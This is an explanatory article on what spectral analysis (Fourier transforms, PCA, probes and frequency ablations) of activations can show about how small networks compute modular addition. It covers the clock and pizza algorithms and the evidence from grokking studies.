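# What spectral analysis of activations can and cannot reveal about model computation

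## What is a spectrum of activations, and what can it be evidence for?

Spectral analysis is a family of methods for rewriting measurements as a sum of simple components and comparing the strengths of those components. In its best-known form, the components are sine and cosine waves, and the result is a spectrum, which lists the strength of each frequency. Engineers apply spectral analysis to sound and radio, and neuroscientists have applied it for decades to electrical recordings of the brain. More recently, researchers have begun using it in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what calculations a trained neural network performs.

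Training sets a network's weights without anyone writing down the method they implement. In small networks that learned modular addition (adding numbers that wrap around, like hours on a clock), researchers started from a handful of strong frequencies and worked out the whole algorithm. But strong frequencies also appear in networks that don't use them and in badly filtered data. How much evidence a strong frequency provides depends on what the researcher transformed and what else they checked.

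### Where the numbers come from

An activation is the number, or vector of numbers, that a unit or layer of a network outputs for a given input. A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or numerals. It first looks up a vector for each token, called the embedding, and then passes it through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the vector at each token separately. Each part adds its output to the vector it received. Researchers call this running total, which starts as the embedding, the residual stream. After the last layer, a matrix turns it into one score, or logit, for each possible output.

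Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied a transformer small enough to write down. Its input is two numbers a and b, each between 0 and 112, followed by an equals sign. Its output is the remainder of a + b after division by 113. The embeddings have 128 entries, and the single layer has 512 MLP neurons. If h₀ is the vector at the equals sign before the layer, then

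h₁ = h₀ + (output of attention)

h₂ = h₁ + W_out · ReLU(W_in · h₁)

logits = W_U · h₂

where each W is a matrix of learned weights and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A researcher can record the activations at any of these points for all 113 × 113 = 12,769 inputs. Ordinary text allows no such complete coverage.

### The discrete Fourier transform

The discrete Fourier transform (DFT) rewrites a finite ordered list of values x(0), …, x(N − 1) as a sum of waves. For each whole number k from 0 to N − 1 it gives

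X(k) = Σ x(n) · e^(−2πikn/N), summed over n = 0, …, N − 1.

The exponential is shorthand for a cosine and a sine. In practice one multiplies the list, value by value, by a cosine wave that completes k cycles over the N points, and adds up the products to get a total C(k). Doing the same with a sine wave gives S(k). Then X(k) = C(k) − i·S(k), and the power at frequency k is

|X(k)|² = C(k)² + S(k)².

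The power spectrum is the list of these powers. It leaves out the phase, the angle of the complex number X(k), which determines where the crests of the wave fall. Because an embedding is a vector, *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) transforms each coordinate of the embeddings of the integers 0 to 999 separately and adds up the powers at each frequency. It then looks for spectral peaks, which are frequencies with more power than their neighbours.

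Twelve points are enough to see how this works. Take a wave of period 4:

1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 0, −1, 0

The wave 1, 0, −1, 0, repeated to fill 12 points, completes three cycles. Multiplying it point by point by a three-cycle cosine gives 1, 0, 1, 0, repeated, which sums to 6. Doing the same with a three-cycle sine gives a sum of 0, so the power at k = 3 is 6² + 0² = 36. The power at k = 9 is also 36, because a nine-cycle cosine takes the same values as a three-cycle one at whole-number points. The power is zero at every other frequency. Real-valued data always have equal power at k and N − k, which is why Nanda and colleagues plot only 56 frequencies for their 113 numbers. Delaying the wave by one step, to 0, 1, 0, −1, changes the phase but not the power spectrum.

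A pattern can also repeat without being a smooth wave. The list 1, 0, 0, 0, written three times, has power 9 at k = 0, 3, 6 and 9. The peak at k = 6 corresponds to a period of 2, though nothing in the list repeats every two steps. Such extra peaks are called harmonics. Similarly, a pattern over the integers that repeats only every ten numbers can also produce peaks at periods 5 and 2.

If we cut the original wave to its first ten points, it completes two and a half cycles, which matches no k. The power is about 10.5 at each of k = 2 and k = 3 and their mirrors, 8 and 7. It is about 1.5 at each of k = 1, 4, 6 and 9, and exactly 1 at k = 0 and 5. The pure wave now has power at every frequency, an effect called leakage, and about a sixth of the total lies outside the four largest peaks. Smith (2007), in *FFT of a Not-So-Simple Sinusoid*, explains that leakage occurs in the same half-step case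 because the DFT treats the list as though it repeated forever, and the wave doesn't continue smoothly from one copy to the next. Here the values where two copies meet are 1, 0, 1, whereas the true wave would run 1, 0, −1.

According to CCRMA's *Frequencies in the "Cracks"*, a page from the same Stanford textbook, a wave one and a half steps away from a DFT frequency still appears there, only about 13 decibels weaker (a factor of 20 in power), however long the list is. The usual remedy is to taper the data smoothly to zero at both ends, which reduces distant leakage but broadens the peaks. Leakage does not arise when a whole number of cycles fits the data. This is the case for numbers modulo 113, which wrap around by construction, and for the periods 2, 5 and 10 in Fu and colleagues' study, which all divide evenly into its 1,000 integers. The cycles in a stretch of text or a brain recording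 may not fit evenly.

Aliasing is a separate limit, because frequencies that differ by a multiple of N, the number of points, are indistinguishable from the sampled values alone. On 12 points, for example, a wave of 15 cycles takes the same values as a wave of 3 cycles, so the DFT assigns both to k = 3.

Any list of numbers has a spectrum, even one with no periodic pattern. For example, a single 1 followed by eleven zeros has power 1 at every frequency. The DFT can write any network's activations as a sum of waves, so only an unusual concentration of power calls for an explanation.

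### Frequency of what?

The meaning of "frequency" depends on which axis the list of activations runs along. In most brain recordings, that axis is time. *Analytical methods and experimental approaches for electrophysiological studies of brain oscillations* (Gross, 2014) shows a typical case, five minutes of magnetic recording over the back of a resting person's head, with a peak near 10 cycles per second. In the work on modular addition, the list runs over possible inputs. A peak there means that the activation would rise and fall if one fed the network 0, then 1, then 2, and so on, although nothing inside the network oscillates while it computes an answer.

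With two inputs, the list of activations becomes a grid. In *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*, Riemenschneider and Frank (2026) place the MLP activations for every pair (a, b) on a 113-by-113 grid, apply a two-dimensional DFT, and pick out the waves that depend only on the sum a + b.

Other researchers apply the transform along the text. *Language Through a Prism* (2020) describes filters that split one neuron's activations across a passage into slow and fast variation, to separate document-scale from word-scale information. The transform can also be applied across layers, but a 12-layer network gives only 12 points, and so only six distinct frequencies above zero.

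| Axis of the list | What a peak means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Input value n | Part of the activation returns every T numbers | Number embeddings in Fu and colleagues |
| Pair of inputs (a, b) | The activation repeats across the grid of pairs | MLP neurons in Nanda and colleagues and in Riemenschneider and Frank |
| Token position | The activation rises and falls along a text | Filtered neurons in *Language Through a Prism* |
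| Layer | The activation rises and falls with depth | One token's vector, followed through the stack |
| Time | Cycles per second | Brain recordings in Gross |
| None (eigenvalue spectrum) | No repetition; a large value marks a direction of high variance | Ranked directions from PCA |

A brain rhythm of 10 cycles per second and a period of ten in number embeddings therefore have only the number ten in common.

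The last row of the table is a spectrum in a different sense. Principal component analysis (PCA) starts from a set of M activation vectors hᵢ with mean h̄ and forms the covariance matrix

K = (1/M) Σ (hᵢ − h̄)(hᵢ − h̄)ᵀ.

The eigenvectors of K are perpendicular directions. The activations vary most along the first, the second accounts for the most remaining variance, and so on. The variances along these directions, from largest to smallest, make up the eigenvalue spectrum. Reordering the activation vectors changes their DFT but not this spectrum. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, trace the method's use in this field to 1991, when Jeffrey Elman applied PCA to the hidden states of a small network as it processed a sentence word by word. *Spectral Lens* (2026) proposes using the spectra of activations and gradients to diagnose language-model training, and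 tests these diagnostics on toy tasks with known Fourier features.

The two kinds of analysis can overlap. In *The Local Interaction Basis*, Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) used PCA and a refinement of it to look for the important directions in the activations of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. Activations along two of the leading directions followed a sine wave across token positions.

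### Probes and ablations

A spectrum describes activations. Two further tools test what one can do with them.

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on activations, usually to predict some property of the input. To predict the residue class of n mod T (its remainder after division by T), the probe learns a weight vector w_r and a constant b_r for each remainder r, and predicts the r with the highest score w_r · h + b_r. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) explains that the probe does not affect the network's training and measures only how well flat boundaries separate the classes at a given layer. The probe is kept simple because a more powerful one can compute an answer that the network never computed, a risk that the review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) discusses. Even a linear probe shows only that the activations contain the information.

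In frequency ablation, the researcher intervenes in the network by transforming the activations, weights or outputs, setting chosen frequencies to zero and transforming back, then measures the change in performance. The researcher can remove the frequencies of interest or keep only those, and Riemenschneider and Frank did both. Their transformers did modular arithmetic in two artificial languages with no shared vocabulary, and the researchers selected the five strongest frequencies for each language and task. Keeping only those five and the mean left average accuracy between 0.941 and 1.000. Removing only those five cut it by 0.987 to 0.996, nearly all of it. So the five frequencies were both sufficient and necessary for the task.

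Ablation can push a network into states that never occur in normal running, a risk Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge for their own experiments. The damage may then come partly from how unusual the state is.

### Four claims

When a researcher reports a spectral peak, there are four different things they might be claiming:

1. The pattern is in the activations, and the method of analysis did not make it.
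2. The information can be read out of the activations.
3. The network uses the information.
4. The network uses it by a particular algorithm.

Each needs its own evidence. To show that the method did not create the pattern, one can repeat the analysis on surrogate data, which are artificial data that keep some properties of the real data but lack the effect being tested. Shuffling the order of the numbers 0 to 999 keeps every embedding but destroys any periodicity, so a peak that remains must have another source. An eigenvalue spectrum does not depend on order, so it needs a different surrogate, such as data with each coordinate shuffled separately. In neuroscience, Gross warns that filtering out a sudden jump in a recording can create oscillations, and that a single brief response to a stimulus adds low-frequency power without being a rhythm.

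A spectrum can have a genuine peak at a period even when linear probes can't recover a number's position within that period from the activations. Fu and colleagues trained a transformer and an LSTM, an older recurrent design, on the same text. The LSTM's number embeddings had more power at period 10 than the transformer's, yet linear probes trained on the LSTM's embeddings predicted n mod 10 no better than chance.

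Determining whether the network uses the information requires examining its later layers. The embedding in Nanda and colleagues' network has six peaks, but only five, the key frequencies, matter much in later layers. The sixth is a real pattern that the network barely uses. PCA has the same limitation. In the middle layer of five modular-addition transformers, Bushnaq and colleagues counted about 14 principal directions that carried variance but looked irrelevant to the output. Their method, which also accounts for each direction's effect on the next layer, kept only 3 such directions.

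The order of this list is not strict. A network's layers are nonlinear, so the network could use information that a linear probe misses. In that case, a successful ablation would be stronger evidence than the failed probe.

The claim about the algorithm requires the most evidence. Ablation can show that a component is necessary without showing what algorithm uses it, and Riemenschneider and Frank say that their results do not establish that the two languages use the same frequencies or the same complete circuit. Nanda and colleagues had to examine the weights to identify the algorithm. They found that the matrix from MLP neurons to logits is almost entirely a sum of sines and cosines at the five key frequencies, which links the peaks to a specific formula for adding two numbers.

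## How do small networks add numbers on a circle with sines and cosines?

In addition modulo 7, the numbers run from 0 to 6 and then start again, so 5 + 4 = 9 becomes 2. Researchers took an interest in modular addition after Alethea Power and colleagues reported a surprising effect in 2022 that they called grokking. Small transformers first learned the answers in their training set but failed on other questions. Long after training accuracy had reached 100%, accuracy on the unseen questions also rose sharply.

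Nanda and colleagues trained their one-layer network on 30% of the 12,769 pairs modulo 113 and tested it on the rest. They used weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so a weight stays large only if fitting the training pairs keeps pushing it back up. The network fitted the training pairs early on, but reached nearly 100% accuracy on the test pairs only after about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training set. Memorising the training answers would not help with the test pairs, so the network had found a general method.

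### The clock algorithm

Nanda and colleagues call the method Fourier multiplication. Others call it the clock algorithm, to distinguish it from a relative called the pizza algorithm.

Imagine the p numbers spaced evenly around a clock face, with n at the angle 2πn/p. Adding b means turning the hand by b's angle, and since a full turn changes nothing, the sum wraps around by itself. The hand can also move faster. At frequency k, the number n sits at the angle w_k·n, where w_k = 2πk/p, and counting from 0 to p takes the hand around k times. The algorithm runs several such clocks at once:

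1. The embedding turns a into the coordinates cos(w_k a) and sin(w_k a) for a few frequencies k, and does the same for b.
2. Attention and the MLP combine the coordinates by the angle-addition identities from school trigonometry. If A = w_k a and B = w_k b are the two angles, so that A + B = w_k(a + b), the identities are:

   cos(A + B) = cos A · cos B − sin A · sin B

   sin(A + B) = sin A · cos B + cos A · sin B

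3. The output matrices score each possible answer c by

   cos(w_k(a + b − c)) = cos(w_k(a + b))·cos(w_k c) + sin(w_k(a + b))·sin(w_k c).

The weights can store cos(w_k c) and sin(w_k c) as constants, so this step is a weighted sum. The same matrices add up the scores over all the frequencies. Every wave reaches its maximum of 1 at the right answer, while at wrong answers the waves tend to cancel.

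Take 5 + 4 modulo 7 at frequency 1. The number 5 sits at about 257° and 4 at about 206°. Their cosines are −0.223 and −0.901, and their sines are −0.975 and −0.434. The first identity gives 0.200 − 0.423 = −0.223 and the second gives 0.975. These are the coordinates of the angle 103°, which is where the number 2 sits. The scores for all seven answers are:

| Answer c | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Frequency 3 | Sum |
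|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

Frequency 1 alone ranks the right answer first, but by only 0.38, because the answers next to it score 0.62. All three frequencies together increase the lead to 3.5.

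The problem is worse modulo 113. At frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 = 112 and 112/113 of a turn is almost a full turn. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so adding the two waves rules it out. Further frequencies rule out other wrong answers that score almost as high as the correct one.

### Where the multiplication happens

Step 2 multiplies a quantity that depends on a by one that depends on b. A weight matrix can't do this because it only adds its inputs in fixed proportions. The transformer can do this multiplication in two places.

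One is attention. At the equals sign, each attention head takes a weighted average of information from a and from b, and the weights themselves depend on a and b. Nanda and colleagues found that the weight on a was close to

0.5 + α(cos(w_k a) − cos(w_k b)) + β(sin(w_k a) − sin(w_k b)),

with one frequency and its own constants α and β for each head. This formula explained at least 97.9% of the variance in every head, meaning that share of the variation across inputs. The head multiplies this weight by a vector that also contains cos(w_k a) and sin(w_k a), and the result includes products such as cos(w_k a)·cos(w_k b). Two of the four heads form products this way, at frequencies 35 and 52. The other two have nearly opposite patterns that cancel, and together they just pass the waves along at greater strength. The products at the remaining frequencies must therefore form in the MLP.

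The mathematics of the MLP is simplest if each neuron squares its input instead of applying ReLU, and *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this simplification for its theory. Suppose a neuron receives cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ), where φ is the neuron's phase. Its square contains the term 2·cos(wa + φ)·cos(wb + φ), which equals cos(w(a + b) + 2φ) + cos(w(a − b)). The first part is a wave in the desired sum, a + b, with twice the neuron's phase. In trained ReLU networks, He and colleagues found that each neuron's output weights also form a wave with this doubled phase, cos(wc + 2φ), where c is a possible answer. They also found that the phases of neurons sharing a frequency spread evenly around the circle.

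Adding up many such neurons cancels almost everything except cos(w(a + b − c)) and two unwanted terms half its size, cos(w(2a − c)) and cos(w(2b − c)), which raise the scores of the answers 2a and 2b. For 5 + 4 modulo 7 with all three frequencies, the right answer 2 scores 1.25, up to an overall scale. The answers 3 and 1, which are 2 × 5 and 2 × 4 modulo 7, score 0.375, and the rest score −0.5. He et al. therefore describe the network's output as a flawed indicator of the right answer, though the network is still correct as long as the right answer scores highest.

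Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026), in *Assign and Add*, found an MLP of this kind in a two-layer transformer trained on addition modulo 59. Some of its questions gave the numbers directly and others used variables, as in "b = 17, b + 19". In both cases attention fetched the two numbers and added their vectors, and the same MLP did the arithmetic. With the rest of the network removed, this circuit was 99.94% accurate across every pair of numbers.

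### The evidence from the 113-number network

Nanda and colleagues gathered four lines of evidence that their network runs the clock algorithm. The first, which they call only suggestive, is that periodic patterns appear throughout the network. As a and b vary, one head's attention repeats at frequency 35 and one MLP neuron's activation repeats at frequency 42. A two-dimensional DFT of the logits has only 20 sizeable components, all products of sines and cosines at the key frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

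The weights provide a second, more specific line of evidence. Ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five key frequencies, reproduce the matrix from MLP neurons to logits with an error below 0.55% of its size. Each direction corresponds to a weighted sum of neurons that can be computed for every input. If the network runs the clock algorithm, these sums should be multiples of cos(w_k(a + b)) and sin(w_k(a + b)), and those formulas explained between 93.2% and 98.2% of the sums' variance. A sum of five waves cos(w_k(a + b − c)), with one fitted coefficient each, explained 95% of the variance of all 113³ (about 1.4 million) logits.

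Third, the researchers examined neurons one at a time. For 433 of the 512, a formula containing only sines and cosines of a single key frequency and their pairwise products explained more than 85% of the variance in the neuron's activation. Neurons also affect the logits mainly at their own frequency. For example, the 44 neurons tuned to frequency 14 affect the logits almost entirely through waves of that frequency.

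The fourth line of evidence is ablation. The table gives the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the right answer, averaged over questions. A lower loss is better, and assigning equal probability to all 113 answers gives 4.73.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace the 433 neurons by their formulas | 0.00000025 |
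| Keep only the ten key directions of the MLP activations | 0.00000012 |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the logits | 0.00000007 |
| Remove the ten key directions from the MLP activations | 5.27 |

Removing any one key frequency from the logits also raised the loss significantly, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Deleting about 95% of the frequencies improved the network's performance, so the deleted components were acting as noise.

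The results held in four more networks trained from different random starting weights. Each used three or four key frequencies, though the sets differed from run to run. In all four, removing the key frequencies made performance worse than guessing, and removing everything else improved it. The fit was looser in some other set-ups. One network trained on 80% of the pairs had only two key frequencies, and the clock formula explained just 63.9% of the variance in its logits. Nanda and colleagues still count what it learned as a variant of the same algorithm, but the formula clearly describes this network less completely.

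### The sixth peak

The sixth peak in the embedding's power spectrum looks like the same kind of peak as the five key frequencies, but the network barely uses it. The network produces its answer at the equals sign, and information about a and b can reach that position only through attention. Nanda and colleagues took the Fourier transform of what each attention head copies forward and found sizeable components only at the five key frequencies. The sixth frequency is therefore largely lost at the first layer, and it doesn't reappear in the matrix from neurons to logits. Someone who had only the embedding's spectrum would have concluded that the algorithm uses six frequencies instead of five.

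A researcher who looks only for peaks in the embeddings can also miss the algorithm. In some networks, Nanda and colleagues replaced weight decay with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. The embeddings of these networks did not concentrate on a few frequencies. Yet when dropout switched off half the neurons at a time, the clock formula still explained 86% to 89% of the variance in the logits.

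### Following the frequencies through training

Once they knew the key frequencies, Nanda and colleagues used ablations to measure how much the network relied on them at each stage of training. Restricted loss is the loss after deleting everything from the logits except the constant term and the key-frequency waves in a + b. It measures how well the clock algorithm would do alone. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs after deleting only the key frequencies. A memorised table spreads over many frequencies, so removing five barely affects it, and excluded loss stays low while the network relies on memorisation.

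Up to about epoch 1,400, training loss and excluded loss fell together, as expected from memorisation. From then until epoch 9,400, training loss and test loss stayed flat, but excluded loss rose, so the network's answers to the training questions had come to depend on the key frequencies. Restricted loss also began to fall during this period. Test loss dropped suddenly only between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, as weight decay removed the memorised answers that had been interfering with the new circuit.

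Grokking was thus the late and visible part of a gradual change. In a run without weight decay, excluded loss never rose and the network never generalised. These measures are hard to use for prediction because they require the key frequencies of the finished network. The paper mentions a version that avoids this by testing all 56 frequencies and taking the largest excluded loss, but also says that its methods can't predict when the sudden drop will come.

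### Why training finds waves

The network learns to use sines and cosines without having trigonometry built in. Three theoretical accounts, all for networks simpler than a transformer, explain different parts of how these waves arise.

In *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) study the end point of training using the margin, which is the right answer's logit minus the highest wrong one, on the question where that difference is smallest. Larger weights inflate any margin, so they ask which network has the largest margin for a fixed overall size of weights. With very weak regularisation (a penalty on large weights), the best solution approaches this network. Extending a result by Morwani and colleagues for two inputs, they prove that in this network every neuron's weights form a cosine of a single frequency, and that every frequency has at least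 one neuron.

The modulo 7 example gives some intuition for why more frequencies help. Three waves, each at a third of the strength, give a lead of 3.5/3 ≈ 1.17, compared with 0.38 for one wave at full strength.

The proof requires a network with at least 4(p − 1) neurons for two inputs, or 448 when p is 113. It also assumes that weight size is measured in a particular way and that each neuron raises its input to a power. It describes the best network but doesn't show how training reaches it.

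Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, follow the course of training instead. They study two-layer networks with squaring neurons that start from very small weights and train on all input pairs. At first almost every neuron is dormant, contributing next to nothing to the output. Each dormant neuron slowly turns towards the direction that would best reduce the remaining error, and for modular addition they prove that this direction is a wave of a single frequency. When a group of neurons has grown enough, the loss drops, that frequency disappears from the error, and the process repeats with another frequency. The loss therefore falls in steps, and the network learns the frequencies strongest in the input encoding first. In one simulation modulo 20, they built the encoding from waves of frequency 1, 3 and 5 with strengths 10, 5 and 2.5, and the network learned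 them in that order.

Most experiments, including Nanda and colleagues', encode each number as a list of zeros with a single 1. Such a list has equal power at every frequency, so this ordering rule doesn't favor any of them. The task doesn't favor any frequency either. If we multiply every number by 3 modulo 113, all correct sums stay correct, but a wave of frequency 1 in the new numbers is a wave of frequency 3 in the old ones. Riemenschneider and Frank find all 12,656 relabellings that preserve modular addition in this way. Since 113 is prime, we can turn any nonzero frequency into any other by choosing the right relabelling.

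He and colleagues explain how a neuron's random starting weights determine which frequency it ends up with. The weights start with a little of every frequency, and these components grow at different rates during training. They prove that the component with the largest starting size and the best-aligned phases grows exponentially faster than the others, and they call this a lottery ticket mechanism. The mechanism is consistent with Nanda and colleagues finding different key frequencies in every run.

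These theories explain convincingly why a neuron carries one clean wave, but much less well why a whole network should use so few frequencies. Li and colleagues' theorem predicts that a network will use every frequency. Their trained networks used all 23 frequencies modulo 47, and He and colleagues' networks used all 11 modulo 23. But Nanda and colleagues' main transformer used 5 of 56, even though its 512 neurons exceed the 448 that the theorem requires. Rangamani (2025) notes this mismatch in *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* and leaves its cause as an open question.

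### Removing frequencies from other networks

Rangamani trained a recurrent network, which reads a, b and the equals sign one after another and updates a single state vector. It learned addition modulo 113 from 30% of the pairs and settled on six frequencies. Projections of the final state onto the directions matching these frequencies fitted waves in a + b with errors of 0.3% to 1.7%. To test whether the network used these frequencies, Rangamani removed them from the output matrix, first one at a time and then cumulatively.

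| Frequencies removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 47 | 100% |
| 47, 29 | 100% |
| 47, 29, 54 | 87.3% |
| 47, 29, 54, 6 | 28.3% |
| 47, 29, 54, 6, 15 | 6.2% |
| All six, including 20 | 0.885% (chance) |

Removing any single frequency left accuracy at 99.4% or higher, so by that test alone, all six would have seemed unused. They are redundant, since five waves are usually still enough to identify the right answer. Accuracy is also insensitive here because it changes only when a wrong answer overtakes the right one, whereas the loss that Nanda and colleagues used rises as soon as the right answer's lead shrinks.

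Rangamani could remove each frequency cleanly from the output matrix because each had its own pair of directions there. In earlier matrices, removing one frequency also weakened others, so a drop in accuracy would be harder to interpret.

Riemenschneider and Frank included a control for this kind of damage in their experiments on networks for two artificial languages. Besides removing frequencies, they found the eight directions along which the final activations for different answers varied most in one language, then removed those directions while testing the other. Accuracy on addition fell by 0.989 on average, almost to zero. Removing eight directions taken from a separately trained network that solved the same task lowered accuracy by only 0.001, so the collapse came from losing those particular directions. Even so, the vectors for the same answer in the two languages pointed in unrelated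 directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.015. The two languages therefore shared a space for arithmetic, but the same number had a different position in that space for each language.

The clock pattern also appears in a network that produces its answers as images. In *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) trained a diffusion model, which produces an image by removing noise step by step. The letters A to W stood for the numbers 0 to 22, and the model was given pictures of the letters for two numbers, a and b, and had to produce a picture of the letter for their sum. When each letter had one fixed picture, the model's attention values and scores concentrated on four frequencies. Just before the nonlinearity in the MLP, products of waves in a and b dominated, and the angle-addition formulas explained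 87% to 96% of the variance along the directions tested. Neither the embedding before this circuit nor the activations after the nonlinearity showed such concentration, so the peaks could be found only by recording at the right point.

Kim and colleagues' causal test is less direct. In a version with 256 different pictures per letter, they replaced the half-finished answer with a noisy picture of a wrong letter and let the model continue. When they did this early in the 50 steps, the model could still correct the letter, but from step 20 onwards it never did. Across several moduli and two sets of characters, the step at which correction failed closely tracked the step at which the activations stopped being concentrated on a few frequencies (R² = 0.84). We would expect this if the model uses the waves to add. But the intervention changed the frequencies only indirectly, by changing the picture.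 Later pictures also contain less noise and more of the wrong letter, which could explain the failure instead. Removing the frequencies themselves, as Rangamani did, would separate the two explanations.

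## Can different algorithms leave the same spectrum?

Researchers have twice agreed on which frequencies a small network contains but disagreed on how the network uses them. One dispute is about modular addition, and the other is about networks that combine permutations (reorderings of a list), where matrices replace waves.

### The pizza algorithm

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained two kinds of one-layer transformer on addition modulo 59. One had standard attention, and the other had constant attention weights, so its MLP always received the vectors for the two input numbers in equal parts. Both networks arranged the numbers on circles. To check this, the researchers took the leading principal components of the embeddings and measured the share of each component's power at its strongest frequency. The share was about 99.8% for both networks, so this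 spectral test can't tell them apart.

The clock algorithm multiplies waves in a by waves in b. With constant attention, no multiplication can happen before the MLP, which receives only the average of two points on a circle. To see what the average preserves, let m be half the sum of the angles wa and wb, and let d be half their difference. Then wa = m + d and wb = m − d, and the angle-addition identities give

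cos(m + d) + cos(m − d) = 2 cos d · cos m,

because the products of sines cancel. In terms of a and b,

cos(wa) + cos(wb) = 2 cos(w(a − b)/2) · cos(w(a + b)/2)

sin(wa) + sin(wb) = 2 cos(w(a − b)/2) · sin(w(a + b)/2).

Halving both lines gives the coordinates of the midpoint. The sum a + b determines which line through the centre of the circle the midpoint lies on. The difference a − b determines how far it is from the centre. Here are four pairs that add up to 2 modulo 7, at frequency 1:

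| Pair | Direction of the midpoint | Distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 51° | 1 |
| 5 + 4 | 231° | 0.90 |
| 0 + 2 | 51° | 0.62 |
| 6 + 3 | 231° | 0.22 |

The two directions are exactly opposite, so all four midpoints lie on one line. Each answer has its own line, and the lines cut the disc like a pizza, hence the name.

The network still has to recognise the line, whichever side of the centre the midpoint is on. Absolute values do this, and two ReLU neurons can compute one, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). If t is the midpoint's angle, then |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t, and doubling the angle turns half the sum back into the whole sum. The score for answer c is then approximately

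|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

The clock's score is cos(w(a + b − c)), without the extra factor. That factor appears because the midpoint between a and b moves towards the centre of the circle as they move apart. When a and b are on nearly opposite sides, as 6 and 3 are here, every answer scores close to zero and the right one is hard to pick out.

Zhong and colleagues found more circles in the network at twice the frequency, where opposite points coincide. These circles were clear in the embedding, but alone they gave only 16.7% accuracy.

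### How to tell the clock from the pizza

Zhong and colleagues devised two measures that use more than the embeddings. The first, gradient symmetricity, compares the gradients of a logit with respect to the two input vectors. Each gradient is the direction in which a small change to that vector raises the logit fastest. In the pizza algorithm, the logit depends only on the sum of the two vectors, so the gradients for a and b are identical. In the clock algorithm, they point at the angles w(c − b) and w(c − a), so their cosine similarity is cos(w(a − b)), which averages zero over all pairs.

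Distance irrelevance measures how little the correct answer's logit depends on a − b. It is the standard deviation of this logit among pairs with the same difference, averaged over all differences and divided by the standard deviation over all pairs. The result is 0 if a − b completely determines the logit, and close to 1 if a − b has no effect on it.

| Measure | Constant attention | Standard attention |
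|---|---|---|
| Power at the strongest frequency of each embedding component | about 99.8% | about 99.8% |
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.4% | 33.4% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with only three circles kept | 91.4% | 100% |

The constant-attention network matches the pizza algorithm almost perfectly. The other network is closer to the clock algorithm, but it isn't a pure clock, because its gradient symmetricity is well above the expected value of about zero.

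The researchers also kept one circle at a time in the constant-attention network and fitted both formulas to all its logits. The pizza formula explained 99% of the variance and the clock formula 75%. The clock formula fits this well because the two formulas differ only by a factor that is never negative. Someone who tried only the clock formula might have taken 75% as decent support for the wrong algorithm.

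Zhong and colleagues varied the mix of constant and standard attention to see what determines which algorithm a network learns. Networks with mostly constant attention learned the pizza, and as the share of standard attention increased, the learned algorithm changed fairly sharply to the clock. Wider networks needed a larger share of standard attention to learn the clock. Zhong and colleagues' explanation is that extra width makes the linear layers more capable but helps attention less, because each attention weight is still a single number. Some networks may use the clock on one circle and the pizza on another.

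This applies only to networks whose embeddings formed clean circles. Those networks made up 34% of the one-layer transformers and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. In some of the others, the embeddings formed lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left the algorithms these networks use for later study.

### Are they really two algorithms?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the clock and the pizza are versions of a single, more abstract procedure, modelled on the Chinese Remainder Theorem. By this theorem, the remainders after division by 7 and by 13 together determine a number modulo 91. If they are 3 and 10, the number is 10. A prime such as 59 can't be factored this way, but a ReLU neuron tuned to one frequency still responds only to answers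 that lie close together on its circle, so neurons at several frequencies can together narrow the answer down. The researchers prove that the number of frequencies needed for the correct answer to score well above the others grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and the number in their trained networks grew at about that rate.

McCracken and colleagues' results also help explain why Nanda and colleagues' transformer used so few frequencies. MLPs with one hidden layer and fixed input encodings learned every frequency, but adding a trainable embedding or a second hidden layer cut the number to a handful. McCracken and colleagues don't know why these changes reduce the number.

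Their account is compatible with Zhong and colleagues' findings, because it leaves open how a network computes each wave. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) go further and argue that the computation itself is the same. Their argument depends on the phases φ and ψ in a neuron's input before the ReLU, cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ). The power spectrum along a or b is the same for any φ and ψ. But if φ = ψ in every neuron, the neurons can respond only to the midpoint of the points for a and b, as in the pizza algorithm. If φ and ψ vary independently, the neurons together keep a and b separate.

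The choice of phases changes the output. In the theory of He and colleagues, neurons have equal phases and square their inputs. The desired wave and the two unwanted terms in their output add up to

2 cos²(w(a − b)/2) · cos(w(a + b − c)),

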